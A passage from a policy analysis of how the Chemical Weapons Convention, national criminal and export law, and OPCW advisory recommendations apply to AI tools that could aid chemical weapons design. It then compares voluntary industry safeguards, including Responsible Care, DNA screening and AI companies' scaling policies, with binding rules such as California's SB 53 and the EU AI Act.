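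In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin first found in a frog. The toxin is not on any of the CWC's schedules. The Director-General replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon. The same criterion would cover an unlisted molecule that a model proposed and someone then used as a poison.

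Articles VI and XI place competing demands on member states. Article VI lets them work with toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but requires them to adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that nobody under their jurisdiction develops, makes, transfers or uses the chemicals for anything else. It is also the basis for declarations and inspections in the chemical industry. Under Article XI, states must avoid hampering economic and technological development and should facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful chemistry. They may not maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful chemistry and are incompatible with the convention.

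A law requiring vendors to screen requests for listed warfare agents would be easy to defend under both articles, but denying ordinary synthesis-planning software to whole countries would be much harder to justify. India (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that effective and non-discriminatory implementation of Articles VI and XI is essential. That concern applies to vetted access, which could easily come to mean access only for well-known institutions in rich countries.

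### How the duties reach a company

The CWC binds only its member states, so an American AI company that helped a poisoner could not violate it. Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to make such acts crimes. Each state must also extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad. This last duty covers only natural persons, so the convention does not require a state to prosecute its companies for what they do in other countries.

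States have met this duty in different ways. India gave parts of the convention direct legal effect, as the title of the NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* indicates. The United Kingdom created its own offences in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing or producing a chemical weapon. The Act also applies to British companies acting abroad, which Article VII does not require.

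US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It also covers anyone who knowingly assists another person "in any way" to do so. The wording is close to Article I, but the knowledge requirement matters a great deal for software suppliers, who rarely know what a particular customer intends.

The UN Security Council added a second set of duties in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which also binds the few UN members that have not joined the CWC. Every state must have effective laws against non-state actors who try to make, acquire or use chemical weapons, and against people who assist or finance them. States must also control "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design such weapons if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore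 bring a design program within the resolution by adding it to its national control list.

Some lawyers objected that the Security Council was legislating for the whole world, which they thought the UN Charter did not authorise it to do. Resolution 1540 is still binding, but each government decides what counts as an effective law. Neither the resolution nor the CWC obliges an AI company or a journal to do anything until a national parliament or ministry turns the duty into a rule.

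### Designing a toxic molecule for a safety study

Suppose a company repeats the 2022 toxic-molecule experiment to test its new filter. At this stage the company has only a file, not a toxic chemical. Its purpose is research or protection, and Article II permits both. For the purposes of Article VI, producing a chemical means forming it through a chemical reaction, so the company has produced nothing that its government would have to declare.

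Article I bans the development of chemical weapons, but the convention doesn't define "develop", and lawyers disagree about where research ends and development begins. On a narrow reading, a chemical weapon is a substance, munition or device, so computer work is only research until somebody prepares to make the substance. On a broader reading, a design project with a hostile aim is already development. The broader reading seems better, because states banned development separately from production, and the separate ban would achieve little if it applied only once the substance existed.

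Under both readings, the convention permits the company's work because its aim is peaceful. The OPCW's advisers evidently see no legal obstacle to such work, since Recommendation 14 of their group's final report is that the organisation's staff explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals related to known warfare agents.

The general purpose criterion separates an honest safety study from a weapons project by intention, which is hard to prove because the two could leave similar files. A team that records its purpose, its limits and its plan for the results before it starts will have much better evidence of its intention than one that explains itself afterwards. Inspectors should be more sceptical of a defence ministry than of a drug company, because protective research is lawful and is also the obvious cover for an offensive programme.

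### Releasing a model that could design one

The same company now puts its generative molecular model online. The model is not a chemical weapon, so publishing it does not transfer one. The release could be unlawful only if it assists somebody else.

The phrase "in any way" is so broad that, without a knowledge requirement, it would cover a textbook author whose reader turned out to be a poisoner. That would be hard to reconcile with Article XI, and general international law points to a narrower reading. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies rules between states, concluded in 2001 that a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances. The commission's commentary adds that the state must also have intended to facilitate the act. Lawyers still disagree about which test applies and how far either extends to the CWC.

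Under either test, an ordinary public release is probably lawful, because knowing that someone could misuse the model is different from knowing that a particular customer is building a weapon. Sending the model to a group the developer knew was building one would probably be unlawful under both tests, and the developer would risk prosecution in the United States. If a government laboratory sent the model to such a group, Article I would apply directly, because this would be the state's own act.

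A government could still fail in its own duties by allowing dangerous releases. Article VI requires each state to "ensure" that toxic chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. The more plausible reading is that a state must take reasonable steps against risks it knows about, since no government can prevent every poisoning. On a stricter reading, any misuse would prove a breach.

On that reading, a government's duty to act becomes stronger as evidence of the need grows. The article concerns chemicals, and there is not yet good evidence that controlling AI models is necessary to keep those chemicals in peaceful use. If investigators found that several groups had relied on the same downloadable model to make an agent, a government that had done nothing would find it harder to argue that it had met its duty. It could still choose other measures, such as tighter control of precursors.

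### Answering a user who states a hostile aim

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to kill people with a chemical and asks for help. If a human chemist knowingly gave useful advice in response, that would clearly be assistance. American law has a second offence that fits even better. It is a crime to teach someone how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, which by definition includes weapons that use toxic chemicals, while knowing that they intend to use the teaching for a federal crime of violence.

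When a model answers automatically, it is much less clear who, if anyone, knows the user's aim. The user has stated it, but perhaps no employee has read it. A model is not a legal person, so a court would have to decide whether the company knew. No court seems to have settled this for chemical weapons. A prosecutor could argue that the company built and sold a system that received the statement and answered it. The company could reply that criminal knowledge means a person's knowledge, and that its system answered despite serious efforts to prevent it from doing so.

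A company that leaves an account open after a reviewer has read the conversation is far more legally exposed than one whose system missed the message. Switching off monitoring to stay ignorant would also carry considerable legal risk, because American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

British law relies less on what the supplier knows. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to provide instruction in making or using chemical weapons, including by making the instruction generally available. The accused has a defence if their action was wholly for a purpose other than assisting terrorism. An AI developer or an editor could probably show this for ordinary chemistry. It is uncertain whether a company "provides" whatever its model writes.

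Chemical weapons law may also leave out many smaller crimes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritant chemicals on surfaces that her husband's lover would touch, causing a minor burn. Prosecutors charged her under the chemical weapons statute, but the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover such a local crime. The facts alleged in *Gates v. OpenAI* are more serious, but they also concern one household. An American court might therefore leave a case like that to ordinary laws on assault and murder, though a chatbot's developer would still have good reason to stop the poisoning.

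### Export controls and the exemption for published research

Export law already covers some knowledge as well as goods. The Australia Group's participants agree on lists of chemicals, equipment and related technology, and put them into national law. In the European Union, exporting includes sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically, or making it available to someone abroad, so an email can need a licence.

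General drug-design software is mostly not on the lists. Under European law, an exporter still needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities say it may be intended for chemical weapons, and an exporter who is aware of such a use must tell the authorities. American rules similarly restrict exports based on the customer's intended use. These rules suit a vendor with a few known customers, because it can check who they are and ask what they do, but they are of little help to a developer whose model is downloaded by thousands of strangers.

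Published information and basic scientific research are largely exempt, because scientists could hardly work if every journal article needed a licence, and controlling what is already public achieves nothing. If a trained model contained controlled technology, sending it privately to one foreign laboratory might require a licence, but posting it for everyone probably would not, even though a public release cannot be recalled.

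The exemption does not excuse anyone who knowingly helps with a weapon. American rules separately forbid American citizens and companies from supporting chemical weapons work abroad, even when the item needs no licence. So an author who publishes a model and then advises a weapons programme on using it could not cite the publication as a defence.

Governments have noticed that these rules may be out of date. At a conference in Berlin in June 2024, the German arms control official Günter Sautter said that states needed to look at how export control regimes should adapt (Stickings, 2024, *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*). With cloud laboratories, officials also have to decide what crossed which border, because a customer in one country may send a design to a laboratory in a second and have the results delivered to a third.

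A narrow reform would keep the exemption for papers and ordinary software but remove it for trained models that are much better than public tools at planning difficult syntheses. Even this would need a capability test, and such tests hardly exist for chemistry. It would also have to satisfy Article XI, since many chemists would want the same models for peaceful work.

### What the OPCW can and cannot do

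The OPCW has three main parts. The Conference of the States Parties meets every year and makes the most important decisions. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the work between sessions, and the Technical Secretariat, under the Director-General, carries it out. The organisation cannot prosecute a developer, order a model to be taken offline or retract a paper.

The organisation's strongest tool is inspection. The 2027 budget provides for a return to 241 inspections of the chemical industry, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Inspectors check chemicals and the plants that handle them, so their visits will rarely reveal how someone used an AI model. A member state that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. In principle the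 site could be a computing centre, but in the convention's first 28 years no state used this power even for a suspected weapons plant.

The Secretariat mostly has to wait for states to ask it to act. In March 2026, when discussing allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat could not act on its own initiative. It therefore could not open an investigation into a chatbot on its own initiative either.

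The OPCW group accepts this limit in its final report, stating that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. But the group still argues for an active role, in which the OPCW could join international talks on AI rules and contribute to "certification standards" for preventing misuse in chemistry. Such certification would give vendors the standard they currently lack.

The report does not describe such a standard. According to the OPCW summary, some of the group's members looked at ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI systems, at their June 2025 meeting, alongside the European Union's AI Act and a US risk framework. A general management standard might confirm that a company has a safety process without showing that its software refuses dangerous requests. A chemistry standard should therefore include tests of the software's performance.

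The OPCW already runs proficiency tests for the laboratories that analyse its samples. It could use that experience to help write tests for the software and leave certification to independent bodies. If pharmaceutical companies and universities bought only certified software, vendors would have a commercial reason to comply, but certification would not stop anyone from downloading an uncertified tool.

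### From the September ideas to the final recommendations

The subgroup that discussed self-regulation in September 2025 proposed more ambitious measures than the whole group adopted. Its members wanted a governance framework for AI tied to the CWC, including transparency and systems that outsiders can audit. They also saw a role for the OPCW in setting technical standards with developers, publishers and private companies, according to the OPCW summary. The table compares their main proposals with the final report's recommendations 3 to 6, on outreach.

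| Idea discussed in September 2025 | Closest recommendation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell developers of chemical AI about the CWC | 4 and 5 | The OPCW would also keep a list of vendors and form partnerships |
| Promote self-regulation | 4 | The phrase became "active governance approaches" |
| Promote safety by design | None | The report discusses safeguards but does not recommend this approach by name |
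| Work with developers to watch for generation of scheduled chemicals | 6 | The OPCW would draw up warning signs for national authorities |
| Work with developers to watch for abuse of datasets | None | A later recommendation covers data management by member states |
| Set technical standards with developers and publishers | 3 and 5, in part | Dialogue remains, without a commitment to write standards |

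The most important change is to recommendation 6. In September, the subgroup wanted to involve the developers of generative AI, but the final list of warning signs is for authorities in member states. Somebody would still have to persuade the developers to look for the signs and pass on what they find.

Recommendation 4, which is more practical, is for the OPCW to maintain an up-to-date list of vendors, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. According to the final report, a place on the list would not be an endorsement. The list would show which suppliers already have safeguards and which the OPCW should approach first. It should stay confidential, because the same information would help someone looking for a tool without safeguards.

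Publishers appear in recommendation 5, which is about partnerships and dialogue. It does not ask journals to adopt a dual-use rule, send risky papers to specialists or withhold anything, so a publisher could follow it just by taking part in discussions.

The final report also weakened some proposals from June 2025. Members had suggested a permanent AI unit under the Scientific Advisory Board, ethical guidelines for AI in chemical security, and monitoring systems for dual-use AI within the OPCW. The report instead recommends continued monitoring, possibly through occasional expert meetings, and hiring staff who understand AI.

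The need for members from 14 countries to accept the final text by consensus probably explains much of this. Hotchkiss and Mousannif, in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the group's analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and member states. This division of labour is sensible, but it means any decision to promote self-regulation in earnest must come from governments or the Director-General.

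### What has followed

The OPCW published the report in early March 2026. On 10 March, the Director-General said that it still needed formal adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board, which was due to meet in May, and then his own endorsement.

The clearest new commitment is a two-year post at the OPCW, advertised in *Senior Science Policy Officer (AI, Data Sciences and Knowledge Management) (P-4)*, for someone to follow developments in AI, advise colleagues and coordinate AI projects across the Secretariat. Applications closed on 4 March, a day after the date on the report, so the OPCW had evidently planned the post before it received the final recommendations.

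The same person is to run the organisation's knowledge management and raise money from donors. The advertisement does not mention contact with AI companies, chemistry software vendors or publishers. The estimated pay is about $127,000 a year, roughly half what Anthropic offered a policy manager for chemical weapons that month. International salaries are often tax-free, which narrows the gap, but the OPCW will still struggle to compete for people who know both fields. Later in 2026 it was also recruiting for the supervisor's post, with applications open until 14 September, according to the OPCW's *Science Policy Adviser (P-5)*.

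Member states received the report politely in March. Germany welcomed the AI post and looked forward to "concrete steps" on the recommendations (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). The European Union wanted outside experts and civil society involved, and offered to keep funding the work (Attas, 2026, *Statement of the European Union*). The Czech Republic (2026) stressed that the Secretariat should monitor new technologies, and Ukraine (2026) commended the expert group.

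India was more cautious and wanted member states to consult on the recommendations first, considering their costs and their effect on the Secretariat's priorities. It also thought that all members should discuss ethical oversight of AI. Consulting everyone may delay action, but voluntary rules that a few rich countries wrote with their own companies would have little authority elsewhere.

Workshops have been the OPCW's most regular activity on AI. In October 2024, it held a conference in Rabat with Morocco, with 190 participants from governments, universities, industry and other organisations. An OPCW (2025) note describes strong interest at the conference in giving developing countries access to the benefits of AI. In June 2025, the OPCW and China held a four-day seminar in Shanghai on AI and chemical safety, according to DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*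 (2025). A workshop on AI in the chemical industry followed in Seoul in 2026.

The OPCW has had some contact with AI companies, mostly through individual experts. People from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture attended a meeting of specialists at the OPCW in April 2024, according to *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025). Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind later led the subgroup on synthesis and automation. These experts can explain what the technology does, but their participation does not commit their employers to any safeguard.

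Neither the OPCW nor any large publisher seems to have announced a partnership of the kind in recommendation 5, and the OPCW does not appear to have published results from contacting vendors, though private conversations may have taken place. The Secretariat could easily arrange a first test of self-regulation by writing to the suppliers on its list, asking which safeguards they use, and reporting the totals without naming anyone.

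The Conference of the States Parties held its first session under the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. According to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, the programme included the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council and cooperation on peaceful chemistry. The British delegation said that AI could support verification and peaceful chemistry but might also change the risk of proliferation, and that the OPCW must anticipate such changes instead of reacting to them.

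That was a little more urgent than the year before, when the Republic of Korea's *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) noted the "dual nature" of AI and praised the advisers' work. But the British statement concerned the OPCW's own expertise and verification tools and did not mention self-regulation, software vendors or publishers. American officials have emphasized companies more. At a conference in London in October, Cassandra Simmons-Brown of the US Department of War called collaboration with industry her team's highest priority, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*.

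### Could the 2028 review conference change the rules?

Member states review the whole convention about every five years and must take scientific and technological developments into account. The next review is in 2028. The United Kingdom wants it to bring "substantial reform" of verification, and had already told the Executive Council in October that states should update the system in light of new technology, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

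Amending the convention to mention AI would be very difficult, because any member state can block an amendment by voting against it. It would also be largely unnecessary, since the general purpose criterion already covers any toxic chemical that someone designs with AI for a hostile purpose. States can add chemicals to the schedules more easily, and four new entries took effect in 2020, but longer lists would not specify what AI developers must do.

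An agreed interpretation would be more useful. In 2021, the Conference voted that the convention's exemption for law enforcement does not cover spraying certain drugs that act on the brain. The decision clarified the convention without amending it. States could similarly declare that designing a toxic molecule on a computer with hostile intent counts as development, and that safety research does not. This would help prosecutors and protect honest researchers.

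They could also ask the Secretariat to work with vendors, publishers and AI developers on a voluntary standard, and to report each year on how many have adopted it. This would give the OPCW a clear political mandate for the outreach its advisers recommended. Agreement is far from certain, because the review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without a consensus report. But the annual Conference can vote when consensus fails, as it did in 2021, so states that want such a standard do not have to wait until 2028.

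## Do voluntary safeguards last, and where has law replaced them?

OPCW member states may take years to agree on a standard for AI in chemistry. Until then, most safeguards depend on companies, publishers and researchers keeping voluntary promises. Other industries have made such promises for decades, and economists have measured the effects of some of them.

### The case for and against self-regulation

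Companies can act sooner than legislatures. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would add as its models became more dangerous. California did not require large developers to publish anything similar until 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

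Companies also know their own technology best. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that a US national commission used this argument after the 2010 BP oil spill to recommend that drilling companies copy Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Responsible Care operates in about 60 countries, whereas a regulator's authority mostly stops at the border.

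Concern for reputation may give careful companies a reason to press careless ones, because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how this might work without formal punishment. Executives can embarrass a laggard at a meeting, and companies may come to see good practice as normal and can learn it from one another.

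The same shared reputation creates the main problem. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers the consequences of failure, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. King and Lenox add that bad performers may join a programme to hide among good ones, and that members may adopt its rules only on paper. If outsiders cannot tell good members from bad, membership protects a company's image however it behaves.

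*The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) applies these objections to AI. Sofi compares the chemical weapons specialists at AI companies to treaty inspectors who answer to a chief executive in a competitive market. The companies can overrule or dismiss these specialists, who have no duty to report their findings to any outside body. He expects such arrangements to fail under competition.

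### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care began after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association launched the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

The programme had more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much a company had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but each chose its own target. They also graded their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

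King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the data did not depend on the programme. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than that.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme started, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

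The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. If a member had published only its own figures, they would have looked like proof that the programme worked. AI companies also mostly report this kind of evidence, such as a new classifier that outperforms the last one. Such evidence cannot show what the companies would have done without their voluntary policies.

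Comparing members with non-members has its own weakness, because companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes it cheaper for the whole firm to join but does not directly reduce pollution at the firm's plant in Louisiana.

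Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the firm's other plants. The draft, which used fewer plants, also found a smaller increase in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

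### Why accidents may have fallen

The same two economists found a much better result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

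This figure depends heavily on the statistical correction. In the raw data, members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. According to the researchers' slides, their model implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. Members tended to be larger firms in dirtier parts of the industry, but that is still a very large gap. The result was also significant only at the 10% level. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, found that membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This estimate is easier to believe, and it would still mean that the programme prevented more than a quarter of the accidents members would otherwise have had.

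Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what companies stood to gain. Accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and several of the pollutants were not regulated, so a company could spend a lot and get little back. The researchers conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

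AI safeguards in chemistry involve both kinds of problem. A poisoning that investigators trace to one company's chatbot would resemble an industrial accident, because that company would face lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies therefore have a strong reason to refuse direct requests for a nerve agent. The risk from a downloadable model or an unscreened design tool is more like pollution. Its developer may never learn that it contributed to an attack, and reducing the risk may mean giving up a feature or release that customers want. Self-regulation is likely to be weakest for these models and tools.

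### Did outside certification help?

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the chemical industry was responding to critics with a new management system and a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by King's own school, the Tuck School of Business, gives his account of a government report that credits his research with helping the programme to "achieve its promise".

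Later studies did not find that the change helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but the two results together are discouraging.

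A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system without checking whether its plants polluted less. A certificate for chemistry software could fail in the same way if it covered only the vendor's procedures.

An outside check also needs consequences for those who fail it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which appears to have reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, and they competed less with one another. It could also report a bad plant to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. No comparable regulator backs the voluntary rules of chemistry software vendors.

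### What happened to DNA screening

Screening DNA orders is a closer comparison, because its purpose is to prevent weapons. By one estimate, members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen about 80% of the DNA that companies synthesise worldwide. They do this even though screening costs them money and sometimes loses them a sale.

Voluntary screening has not been enough. In one test, 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA that, combined, would have been enough to make the 1918 influenza virus, partly because they had no way to compare their orders. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have produced neither the coverage nor the effectiveness required. The think tank estimates that roughly 80% of providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Although the consortium's figure is that high, it is a share of the market rather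 than of providers. A few large firms can produce most of the world's synthetic DNA while many small ones screen nothing, and someone intending harm needs only one provider that doesn't screen.

American policy is moving from voluntary screening towards law. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce require providers to screen both orders and customers. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, calls such screening "immediately needed" while the government develops a broader system. It does not appear to have passed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch has designed screening rules only for federally funded science,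 which leaves everyone else to Congress.

Much of the industry supports compulsory screening, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). Firms that already screen have a commercial reason to support it, because they compete with firms that save the expense. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that a uniform rule would remove this disadvantage. They cite a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and note that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper.

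Custom synthesis firms in chemistry could follow the same path faster. Funders could require their grantees to order only from firms that screen. This needs no new law and would reward careful suppliers. Hopkins expects American market rules to spread DNA screening abroad in a similar way, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. However, a funding requirement would miss private buyers, who are probably the customers a synthesis firm most needs to check.

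### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a voluntary commitment from its policy when it published version 3.0. Earlier versions described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promises a public list of safety goals, which it does not consider binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

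Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

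The company gives other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections against model theft may be impossible for one company to achieve. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

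Little changed immediately for chemical weapons. Anthropic still promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain or improve its classifiers and related protections for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons. The change matters more for models that could help expert teams develop new weapons. For those models, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to resist well-resourced thieves. This leaves a gap, because states are the most likely to want a new chemical agent and the best able to steal a model.

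Williams and Freund responded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. The old pledge had always had exceptions. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second added a broader exception, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred that the company state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep.

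They still have serious criticisms. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. This seems right, since a better-worded voluntary policy will not help if voluntary restraint fails because rivals do not share it.

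Other observers were harsher. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. That goes too far, since the protections against chemical weapons stayed in place. But Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than its footnote allowed. The changelog of its later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists four more versions between April and July 2026, and such frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to know which promises to count on.

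### What rivals have kept

Anthropic's change brought it closer to its main competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. None of the three now promises unconditionally to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate.

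Most of the policies have survived. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind still treat help with chemical weapons as a reason to add safeguards. Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their commitments. There is no clear public evidence that a large developer has done so for chemistry, but nobody seems to be tracking this systematically.

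A company can also keep its framework but ignore it. CFG noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. It also noted that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Anyone who wanted fewer safeguards could switch to the DeepSeek model, though it was not necessarily better at chemistry.

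However, Anthropic also promises in Version 3.0 to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can introduce them at comparable cost. If several companies made this promise, one company's improvement in recognising dangerous chemical requests could spread to the others, but only if companies published how well their safeguards work in chemistry, which they rarely do.

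### What the law now requires

Several governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. The table compares the main AI-specific rules. Training operations are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Rule | Does it name chemical weapons? | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | The code names chemical risks, as does the Act's preamble | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
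| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and model reports, to the public; risk summaries and serious incidents, to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Large developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework, to the public; serious incidents, to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
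| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | No | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and details of algorithms, to the authorities, if the service could influence public opinion | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |

California's law covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical weapon, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Like the companies' own thresholds, this limit excludes most poisonings of individuals and many plausible attacks with a crude chemical.

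SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could probably have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking this law. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so a court might not enforce the promises in its better-known policy.

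The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, as well as describe them. The code of practice explains how, and groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four categories that every signatory must examine. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

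For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in the EU (3%). A $1 million fine is unlikely to change when the developer releases a model, but the publicity might, and so might the prospect of a lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence of negligence.

China had no general AI law by late 2026. Its interim measures prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, which should cover instructions for a chemical attack. A separate governance framework from Chinese standards experts explicitly names chemical weapons but is not binding. The interim measures apply to services for the public and exempt research and development that does not provide one, so they offer little control over a model that people abroad download and run themselves.

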